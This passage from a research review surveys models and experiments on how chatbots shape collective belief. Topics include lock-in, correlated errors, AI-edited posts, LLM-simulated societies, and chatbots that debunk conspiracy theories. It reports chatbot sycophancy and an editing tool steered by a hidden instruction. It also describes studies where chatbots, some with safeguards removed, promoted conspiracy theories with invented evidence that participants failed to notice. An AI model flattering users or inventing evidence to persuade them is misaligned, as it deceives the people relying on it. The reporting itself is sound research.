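| Person 3 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros mean that people do not talk to one another. λ1 is how strongly the developers train the chatbot on its users' preferences, and λ2 is how much the users trust the chatbot.

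In this model, confidence is the amount of evidence that a belief seems to rest on. The chatbot adds up the confidence of all its users, discounted by λ1. Each user then adds the chatbot's confidence, discounted by λ2, to their own. This step counts the user's own observations twice, because the chatbot's estimate already contains them. In the next round, the chatbot takes in the inflated confidence and passes it back to everyone. Each trip around the loop multiplies the circulating confidence by the loop gain, (*N* − 1)λ1λ2.

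When the gain is 1 or less, private observations accumulate fast enough for beliefs to converge on the truth. Above 1, the circulating confidence grows exponentially while each person still makes only one observation per round. New observations soon have almost no effect, and the shared belief stops changing. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this with 15 simulations at each of three gains. At 0.9, beliefs approached the truth; at 1.0, they did so with too much confidence; and at 1.1, every simulation settled on a wrong value.

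The published theorem is misstated. It refers to each person's private belief, which in this model is the average of that person's own observations and always approaches the truth. The proof in the appendix uses the aggregate belief, which also includes the chatbot's estimate, and this is the belief that locks in. People in the model therefore have the evidence that would correct them but give it no weight, much as people do in an information cascade.

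The theorem does not set a minimum size for the error. Because the observations are independent and correct on average, a large population tends to freeze near the truth. With 100 users and trust of 0.11 in each direction, the gain is 1.21, and the error in the frozen estimate would typically be only a few per cent of the error in a single observation. Lock-in is more dangerous if the early evidence misleads everybody in the same direction, or if the world later changes and nobody notices.

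The threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that the chatbot adds up its users' confidence. With 100 users, mutual trust only has to exceed 0.1 for lock-in, and with a billion users and fixed λ1, almost any trust in the chatbot would be enough. If the chatbot instead averages its users' confidence, so that λ1 = 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out and the gain is simply λ2. The gain then stays below 1 as long as users trust the chatbot even slightly less than their own judgement. Adding is the right way to pool independent evidence, but nobody has shown that a language model's stated confidence grows in proportion to the number of people whose text it learned from. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that a poll of millions may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

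They also simulated the loop with language models instead of equations. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that could see those opinions. The simulated people repeatedly consulted the authority and revised their views. On all four topics, their opinions ended up close together and near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by staying on the US Supreme Court, opinions began in two camps and had gathered at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

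This is weak support for the theorem, because the prompts pushed towards the result. They described the authority as an expert and specified how much the simulated people should trust it. They also ruled out answering that the issue is complex and required an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, so it could not offer a compromise. No new evidence arrived during the runs, so they did not test resistance to evidence, which is the defining feature of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call for simulations that include new evidence, and their search for lock-in in real ChatGPT conversations gave mixed results.

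### When the AI averages its users

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled a population with an AI that averages people's beliefs. Each person starts with one private clue, then repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of their acquaintances' beliefs and the AI's output. The AI in turn moves towards a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. Because the weights in each average sum to one, beliefs can't grow without limit, and everyone always arrives at the same belief. That shared belief can still be wrong, which Acemoglu and colleagues judge by comparing it with the plain average of all the original clues.

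Even without AI, the consensus is usually inaccurate because people listen mostly to their own group. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, its members hold two thirds of the clues and should have two thirds of the influence. They do in a well-mixed society, but their share rises with segregation and approaches four fifths when the groups hardly talk. An AI that gives the majority more than four fifths of the weight in its training data makes the consensus worse at every level of segregation. Giving extra weight to the minority helps at moderate segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and also fails when they are almost cut off from each other.

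The main theorem is about how fast the AI absorbs its users' current beliefs. If it updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights improve the consensus across a range of societies that differ in segregation and AI use. If it updates too fast, practically no choice does, because the AI learns from beliefs it has just influenced. A fast-updating AI can still help a society if its developers know the social network exactly, which they never do. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that separate AIs, each trained on the group that knows most about a topic, improve learning in every case they consider, and that replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one topic. That result requires the knowledgeable group to be known in advance and to rely on its own AI more than outsiders do.

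People in this model receive no evidence after the start, so a wrong consensus is permanent. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, new observations correct a wrong consensus as long as the gain is below 1. Differences between people shrink in both models, so neither supports the fear that a shared chatbot will make people's beliefs diverge. Neither model covers a chatbot that tells each user something different.

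Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, bring back a threshold by allowing people to magnify errors as they pass them on. In their model, α is the factor by which sharing and ranking enlarge an error, δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and κ is the share of the AI's errors that a filter removes. The AI retrains on society's average error. Errors die out if

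(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

and otherwise grow. The speed of retraining affects how quickly this happens but not which of the two happens.

The condition also allows AI to dampen errors, although Bos and Bosi present the model as an account of AI's risks. Suppose people catch 20% of errors and magnify the rest by 1.3. Without AI, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and errors grow. If people then get 30% of their information from an unfiltered AI, it falls to 0.8 × (0.91 + 0.3) = 0.97, and errors die out. The AI passes on society's errors without magnifying them, so it replaces part of a stronger loop between people. For the same reason, greater reliance on AI alone cannot push a stable population over the threshold in this model.

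That reassurance disappears if people check less because they have a chatbot. If the share of errors they catch falls from 20% to 10%, the left-hand side becomes 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09, which is worse than without the AI. Even below the threshold, a bias in the AI that retraining does not correct leaves a lasting error in society. The equations hold only for small errors, so "growth" here means that a small error gets larger, not that it keeps growing forever.

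### Shared errors without any feedback

Correlated errors can make a group's average worse without any feedback loop. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a quantity with independent errors of variance 1. Each person then revises their estimate, giving a weight of 0.8 to their own answer and 0.2 to the answer of the same AI, whose error has a variance of 0.25. The variance of each person's error falls from 1 to 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.65, so each estimate becomes more accurate on average. But the variance of the group's average rises from 1/1,000 = 0.001 to 0.8²/1,000 + 0.2² × 0.25 ≈ 0.011, nearly all of it from the AI's error.

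With these numbers, the AI improves the average of any group of fewer than 36 people, such as a committee, and worsens the average of any larger group, such as an electorate or a market.

Consulting several AIs helps only if they make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If the 1,000 people split evenly among three AIs, the variance of their average would be about 0.004 with independent errors and about 0.009 with a correlation of 0.77, which is hardly better than with one AI. The true overlap between the models may be smaller, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasters would show some correlation on questions that are hard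 to predict. The models are also several generations old.

The assumption that people err independently matters more. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. At 0.1, the average of 1,000 people has a variance of about 0.10 before anyone consults an AI. An AI whose errors are unrelated to theirs would reduce it to about 0.07. In the example, the AI improves the group average once the correlation between human errors reaches about 0.03. An AI that shares the crowd's errors loses this advantage, and it starts to make the group average worse when its errors have a correlation of about 0.5 with the crowd's average error.

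The important question is therefore whether chatbots make the same mistakes as the public, and weak evidence suggests that they do. Before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of questions as the three models did, with a correlation of 0.87, but this is based on only five categories of question. Spiro found no significant evidence that the models' errors had since spread to Metaculus forecasters. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate than they were.

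### AI that edits what people say to one another

In all these models, people consult the AI. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, instead study AI that rewrites people's posts before others read them. They first tested whether such editing is neutral by having nine language models from five families draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All nine language models shifted the opinions expressed on at least some topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. These shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, and on atheism the two went in opposite directions.

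The mathematical part extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence with some support from experiments with people. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of the view they started with and the opinions they see around them. The weight on the starting view, *s*, is their stubbornness. When a person with opinion *x* posts, others see *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, where ν is the opinion the AI pulls towards and 1 − *m* is the strength of the pull. This is like giving everyone an extra neighbour whose opinion never changes.

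If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence as they receive, the population's average opinion finally shifts by the AI's one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − *s*) / (1 − (1 − *s*)*m*).

The product (1 − *s*)*m* is the loop gain, the share of a shift that survives one round of editing and reading. Suppose average opinion is 0.50, the AI pulls towards 0.70 and *m* is 0.9. One round of editing then moves the average post by 0.02. The average opinion ends up 0.038 higher if stubbornness *s* is 0.3 and 0.095 higher if it is 0.1, with the gain below 1 in both cases.

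Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the process on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using editing effects estimated from one of the language models. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This figure is the maximum across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion, not a typical value. The shift was largest where opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

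The same equations describe dampening if the AI pulls towards the population's existing average, because editing then makes posts less extreme without moving the average. So whether an editing tool amplifies a shift in opinion depends on ν, which a company can change. To show this, Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post, and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported most pro-life posts but supported pro-choice posts only 35% of the time. Most of the difference came from one line in X's instructions, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, neither of the two measures of bias was statistically significant.

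The link between edited posts and changed opinions is an assumption. In the simulations, users who adopt the AI accept every edit, and readers take the edited text for the writer's real opinion. Real users may reject an edit that overstates their view, and readers may discount prose that sounds machine-made. The model also doesn't represent facts, so it can't show whether a shift towards ν makes people better or worse informed. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its tool for improving posts, which was one of the inspirations for the study.

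### Which numbers come from data

These models can be used to prove that an outcome is possible, such as a perfectly rational user spiralling, and to find the threshold at which behaviour changes. Estimating how often the outcome occurs would require measured values for the models' parameters, and few exist. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models respond sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time. Used as π, that rate would be above the turning point of 0.42, but a rate measured on test questions may not hold in ordinary conversation, and the turning point changes with the quality of the evidence. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the bias of the editing but chose the value for users' stubbornness. No one has measured the trust parameters from Qiu and colleagues' model in a real population, so we don't know which side of the threshold any society is on.

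In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted feedback models to the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. This supports the basic premise of the one-person models. It does not prove causation, because something outside the chat could have influenced both the user and the chatbot. Since everyone in the sample had shown delusional thinking, the study also cannot show how common such conversations are.

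## Simulated users and simulated societies

A modeller who uses equations must state exactly how people react to one another. Some researchers use a language model to generate the reactions instead. They describe an imaginary person, show the model what that person would see, and ask what the person does next. Several hundred of these simulated users in a network make up a small society. Researchers can change the feed for all of them at once, which none of the field experiments did.

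### Building a society out of language models

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, started with 500 personas, which are written descriptions of people for a model to play. Each persona gave the age, income, religion, party, ideology and other traits of a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. A language model added an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, the software picked a user at random, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, determined whether that user would repost something, write about a news story or follow somebody. Users saw ten posts at a time, half from accounts they followed and half from strangers whose posts were popular. The outcome was the network the agents built, including who followed whom and whose posts spread.

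The agents sorted themselves into political camps. The published segregation index implies that only about 8% of links crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers. Strong partisans attracted slightly more followers and reposts than moderates (correlations of about 0.1). Two other language models produced the same general patterns.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these faults can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Their standard feed is poor evidence for this, because half of it consisted of popular posts. A better test is the version that showed strangers' posts newest first. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the camps stayed as separate as before, and partisan users' advantage grew.

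Five other reforms also achieved little. Showing agents more posts from the other party changed almost nothing, because they kept engaging with their own side. Hiding follower counts or biographies had little effect on the network, and demoting heavily reposted content only spread attention more evenly. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced division the most. It raised the share of cross-party links to about 13% and weakened partisans' advantage, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

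Larooij and Törnberg suspect a loop between reposting and following. When an agent reposts something partisan, some of its followers start following the original author, which determines what they see next. Gauthier and colleagues found something similar on X, where people kept following accounts they had discovered through a ranking after that ranking was no longer in use. The loop could help explain why changing the ranking does so little. However, the agents kept the same personas throughout, so the simulation could show them separating into camps but not changing their minds.

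### Polarization written into the personas

In tests with virtual users, echo chambers and extreme voices "always emerged", according to Richter (2025), in *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization*, a news article in *Science*. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) have since shown, in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, that this depends on how researchers describe the users. They used the same kind of platform and changed only the personas. The full personas included many political lines, such as the agent's party and its vote in 2020. If a survey respondent had rated a party or movement at 10 degrees or less on the feeling thermometer, the persona described the agent as hating it, and if the rating was 90 or more, as loving it.

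With all these lines in place, almost no links connected agents from different parties. Removing the lists of loves and hates left the network as segregated as before. Removing the party label as well produced the largest change. When the vote was also removed, the share of cross-party links approached the 21.5% that other researchers had found among American state legislators on Twitter. The agents still had political views, such as being "slightly liberal" and worrying about health care.

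The full personas were too hostile even before the agents met. They rated the two parties 15 points further apart than the survey respondents had. Every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Michailidis and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a survey makes people take positions even on matters they rarely think about, and that a language model then treats each position as an instruction to act on. Adding a line about loving or hating soccer did not weaken the political division. As the political lines were removed from the personas, the agents began to divide over soccer as well, though less sharply.

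No version of the persona, including the shortened one, matched all the benchmarks. Without the lists of loves and hates, the agents' ratings of the parties matched the survey, but their network remained segregated. When the network looked more realistic, the agents were less hostile than the people they represented. The benchmarks are also imperfect because they describe legislators and people who follow politicians.

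This weakens the case that the basic design of social media produces echo chambers. It also weakens the comparison between reforms, even though every reform was tested on the same personas, because a change to the feed can do little if agents almost never follow an opponent.

### Agents that compromise

With different instructions, language models can err in the opposite direction. In a classic experiment on people, groups that leaned one way before a discussion leaned further that way afterwards. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, set up a similar discussion among four agents, whose opinions started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. Polarization would have raised their average above its starting value of 1.5, but the agents mostly compromised. Over 24 runs the average fell by 0.09, and in 21 of them it ended between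 1 and 2.

Liu and colleagues then added a sentence to every agent's profile to test explanations from psychology. Four of the sentences were expected to increase polarization, but none did so reliably. One, about preferring to say what you really think, made the agents talk two and a half times as much without making them more extreme. The only sentence that worked as predicted told agents to avoid holding up the group, and it reduced polarization.

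They also looked for cascades of cooperation. Sixteen agents sat at tables of four, and each decided how many of its 20 credits to put into a shared project. They then saw what the others at their table had given and moved to a new table, and no two agents met twice. Three of the five added sentences changed contributions as predicted. One of them, "You tend to do what the people around you were doing," raised the average contribution in the first round from 5.7 credits to 7.3, before the agents had seen what anyone else gave. They may have copied one another later, but this first increase was a response to the sentence itself.

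Across four simulated settings, including one about housing segregation, 12 of 23 sentences had the predicted effect, so the method sometimes works. But the results can depend on details that should not matter. In a related game, a line about matching other people's contributions lost about two thirds of its effect when it was moved from the end of the profile to near the beginning.

The first-round result is the most troubling for research on cascades, because researchers who mistake obedience to a prompt for a reaction to other people will get the loop gain wrong. The blogger ncase (2025), in *Signal Boost Autumn 2025*, describes two opposing biases. A model may overstate polarization by imitating accounts of it in its training data, or understate it because its developers trained it to be friendly. Even small biases can accumulate over dozens of rounds.

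### Steering simulated opinion

Other simulations test whether someone could deliberately steer a population. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a "human" population using 200 language-model agents with profiles based on Reddit users. They then added 80 agents that argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds. Final opposition to capitalism was 35% with the added agents and 2% without them, while opposition to abortion was 20% with them and 7.5% without. Opposition to feminism barely differed, at 0.5% with them and zero without.

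He and colleagues attribute these differences to the strength of the existing consensus, but this is hard to reconcile with the runs without added agents, in which capitalism ended with more support (89%) than feminism (80%). It is also unclear how many advocates are needed. Among 200 agents, 20 advocates had no detectable effect, but among 50, a single advocate visible to everyone raised opposition from about 10% to 43%. Visibility may matter far more than numbers, which would be important for a chatbot that replies in public threads. Alternatively, the agents may simply defer to whatever appears in their prompts.

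*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) used 50 simulated agents rather than people or language models. The agents follow fixed rules for gossiping about one another's honesty, and weigh what they hear by Bayes' rule. One agent always lies, flatters potential allies and praises itself to large audiences. When the others preferred to talk about agents they already knew, many runs ended with the liar's reputation for honesty above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those runs used a network of small local groups with a few links between them, a common pattern among people. When the agents chose whom to discuss at random, the liar's reputation fell to about 0.1.

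Hearing about the liar made agents more familiar with it and so more likely to talk about it, which created a feedback loop. The model is a reason to ask whether the topic comes from the user or the feed, but it cannot show how strong this loop is among real people.

### Realistic text and realistic behaviour

Language models can write a convincing online discussion. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of Reddit threads, one real and one written by a language model, and asked which was real. People chose wrongly in 39% of the 1,205 judgements analysed, and in 44% of those involving threads by Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta.

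This is a weak test of a simulated society, because the comments can all sound human even if the participants change their minds too easily or not at all. The best judges mentioned excessive agreement or a lack of personality in the AI threads in about a fifth of their explanations. Excessive agreement would distort how opinions change in the simulation.

A more demanding test runs the same kind of experiment on both agents and people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, had 13,835 agents browse real posts from X. In the standard feed, news received 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Replacing two of the forty posts with news raised this share to 7.6%, and replacing four raised it to 12%. An earlier field experiment on people found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative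 to the extra news shown, but it measured news watching instead of clicks and comments.

The largest simulated effect came from moving the two added news posts to the top of the feed, which raised the share to 41%. There is no human result to compare this with, and because an agent reads all forty posts in a single prompt, the effect may reflect how language models treat the start of a prompt more than how people scroll. The feeds also contained posts by real people, not by other agents. The agreement with the field experiment therefore supports using agents to predict individual reactions, but doesn't show whether they are useful for studying cascades.

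### The convergence argument

Simulated users also feature in the debate about whether chatbots will undo the divisions of social media. Dan Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), calls language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. According to Hvylya, Williams builds on Matthews's description of them as "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together.

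One reason to expect convergence is that few companies can afford to build a leading chatbot. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes Burn-Murdoch's comparison with radio and television, whose high barriers to entry favoured elites and experts. The companies also train their models on overlapping sources, which would fit Spiro's finding that models from three of them made similar forecasting errors. Kotran (2026) gives a commercial reason in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, arguing that developers build mainly for businesses and that lawyers, bankers and consultants need accurate answers.

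Having few developers and overlapping sources makes chatbots' answers similar but not necessarily accurate. Kotran's reason does concern accuracy, but a law firm's need for reliable case citations may have little effect on how a free chatbot discusses immigration. Advertising revenue could also reward chatbots' agreement with users, as Brady and Finkel argue. Kotran's conclusion applies to people who consult a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed, not to those who do both.

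### The *Financial Times* simulation

In the *Financial Times* in March 2026, Burn-Murdoch tested the convergence argument using 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. The organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the method in a critique for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, gave half of them views based on the survey, and had them discuss politics with leading chatbots. He then calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the starting opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's reply.

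All the chatbots moved users away from the extremes on average. Burn-Murdoch found that Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left with about equal strength. Hardliners on both sides became more moderate even when the chatbot knew their politics.

Much of this follows from the formula. If two users start a distance *d* apart and the chatbot's replies to them are a distance *e* apart, the users end up 0.8*d* + 0.2*e* apart. They converge whenever the replies differ less than the users do. The table applies the formula to invented users who start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale (*d* = 80).

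| What the chatbot does | Replies to the two users | Final opinions | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both the same moderate answer | 50 and 50 | 18 and 82 | 64 |
| Gives both the same extreme answer | 100 and 100 | 28 and 92 | 64 |
| Leans towards each user | 30 and 70 | 14 and 86 | 72 |
| Repeats each user's opinion | 10 and 90 | 10 and 90 | 80 |
| Goes further than each user | 0 and 100 | 8 and 92 | 84 |

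A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer shrinks the distance by exactly a fifth, even if the answer is extreme. A moderate reply makes every hardliner more moderate, because the formula assumes that users give the reply some weight. The simulation therefore provides no evidence that chatbots change minds. Its informative result is that the chatbot's replies were on average more moderate than the hardliners' own views, even when the chatbot knew those views.

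Rosen-Birch objects to the 20% weight in particular. Burn-Murdoch justified it by citing an experiment in which chatbots were instructed to persuade real people, and an ordinary conversation may have a smaller effect. The weight also can't describe a lasting change that repeats with every conversation. If it did, ten conversations with a chatbot that always gave the same answer would remove 89% of the distance between any two users.

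UnHerd's critic also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which is unfair as stated, because he reports that the result held after he accounted for it. But the formula leaves out the main way sycophancy does harm. Agreement has no effect in it, whereas in the model by Chandra and colleagues, a user becomes more confident each time the chatbot agrees with her. Under the formula, a chatbot can push users apart only by taking more extreme positions than they do. The simulated users also never talk to one another, so the calculation cannot show whether the effect would spread.

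The other half of the column, about social media, has also been criticized. The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), on From Arse to Elbow, argues that Burn-Murdoch offers no evidence that social media is populist. He did cite his earlier analysis, which found that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post. But that finding is about who posts, and the field experiments on feeds found much weaker effects on readers.

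## Experiments on conspiracy beliefs

Burn-Murdoch had to assume how much a conversation with a chatbot changes a user's mind. Psychologists have measured this in experiments, many of them about conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful groups. Such beliefs are a hard test because earlier attempts to correct them usually had small effects. Conspiracy beliefs also spread from person to person, often within days of an event.

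### The original experiment

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For a random group of participants, the model then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence they had given. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Everyone then rated their statement again.

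Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Participants also became slightly less convinced of conspiracy theories they had not discussed. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September, with 2,044 participants in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found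 AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound.

### Specific evidence

The conversations could have worked because people trust a machine that seems neutral, or because they lower their guard in a polite exchange. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations on 1,290 conspiracy believers by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

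| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| The AI's answers are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI uses no evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so tone and framing may still have a small effect. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated one. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons achieved about 79% of the full conversation's effect. This is encouraging for chatbots in public threads, where they may reply only once, although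 most readers of a public reply did not supply the reasons it addresses.

Trust in AI helped but was not essential. Among people whose trust was well below average, the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated one did. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the chatbot was still effective when people took it for a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), which dealt with COVID-19, found that belief fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by nearly twice as much when they thought it was a person. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that the "person" was a machine. Even so, deference to AI cannot be the main explanation for the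 drop in belief.

The participants most relevant to cascades are those whose friends and family share the theory. In the quarter of the sample with the most such support, the conversation still reduced belief by 7.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. This is smaller than the average effect of about 13 points, but the data do not establish that social support caused the difference. The experiment also ended before these people could talk to their friends again, so it cannot show whether their friends would have talked them back into the theory or whether they would have passed the counterarguments on to their friends.

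### Beliefs tied to identity

Many conspiracy theories are part of a hostile view of another group. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). Some discussed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some discussed working from home, and some only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

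The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points, or 16%, compared with the unrelated conversation, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. It reduced belief somewhat less among people who endorsed antisemitic theories most strongly. The conversation did not change how favourably participants viewed Jews overall, but it raised favourability by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 who had viewed them unfavourably.

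Rabb and colleagues recontacted the participants about a month later, and 896 of them responded. About 49% of an individual's initial change in belief was still detectable. Among people who had talked to the debunking chatbot, average belief had first fallen from 82.3 to 67.4, and a month later it had risen only to 70.3. Belief in the control group had also fallen by then, so part of the remaining drop would have happened anyway.

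The participants' claims suggest why a chatbot does better than a leaflet. Among 112 people who discussed the "Great Replacement", the theory that a plot is replacing white populations, 60% of the supporting claims were made by only one person, so no standard rebuttal could cover them all. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with 1,802 Republicans who thought the 2020 election had been stolen. Tailoring arguments to their values worked no better than tailoring them to their factual claims.

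### Events still unfolding

A new conspiracy theory can spread before anyone has gathered the evidence against it. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that began three days after the shooting, with 472 people who suspected a plot, and another with 1,042 people about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

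In each experiment, Google's Gemini either argued against the participant's theory or discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions. A third group read a list of 15 checked facts about the event. Compared with the conversation about pets, debunking reduced belief by 7.0 points after the attack on Trump and 7.5 after Kirk's death. Compared with the list, it reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. These effects are about half as large as those for older theories. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, Gemini relied less on facts and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources.

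A single conversation could dampen several cascades if it also made people cautious about the next rumour, but the evidence that it does is mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people from the debunking group had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden. But the Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan soon afterwards. It slightly reduced belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but the reduction was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. The Kirk follow-up deserves more weight because the researchers preregistered their analysis and 872 believers took part, compared with 270 in the Trump follow-up.

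In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. These were a small share of the total, and excluding them did not change the immediate results. In everyday use, however, such errors could do more damage in the first days after an event, because everyone who asks the same model is exposed to the same mistake and few people yet know enough to correct it. The cascade model has a similar danger when everybody copies a well-informed first source, because they also copy its mistakes.

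### Arguing for the theory

A chatbot that can persuade people with facts may also persuade them with invented evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75. A random half then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for the theory, and the other half to one instructed to argue against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

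For the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards. The table gives the average change in belief for all of these models except GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory.

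| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, true arguments had no clear advantage over false ones, but they produced more of the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The newer models' larger effects may be partly due to length, since they wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as the standard GPT-4o.

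Participants did not seem to notice when the chatbot was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy theory higher than the debunking chatbot for its arguments, new information and collaborative tone, and considered it no more biased. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, participants rated the debunking chatbot higher, and Costello and colleagues do not explain the conflict.

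For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left. Participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second chatbot that had the full transcript and rebutted the claims one by one. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The new beliefs could still be changed, but few people who are misled in ordinary life get such a prompt and thorough correction. Because the correction came so soon, nobody knows how long the effect of promotion would have lasted.

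### An instruction to be accurate

The third experiment tested a truth constraint with human participants by telling GPT-4o to be accurate. This reduced the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. The increase in belief caused by those arguments shrank by almost two thirds, while debunking remained about as effective.

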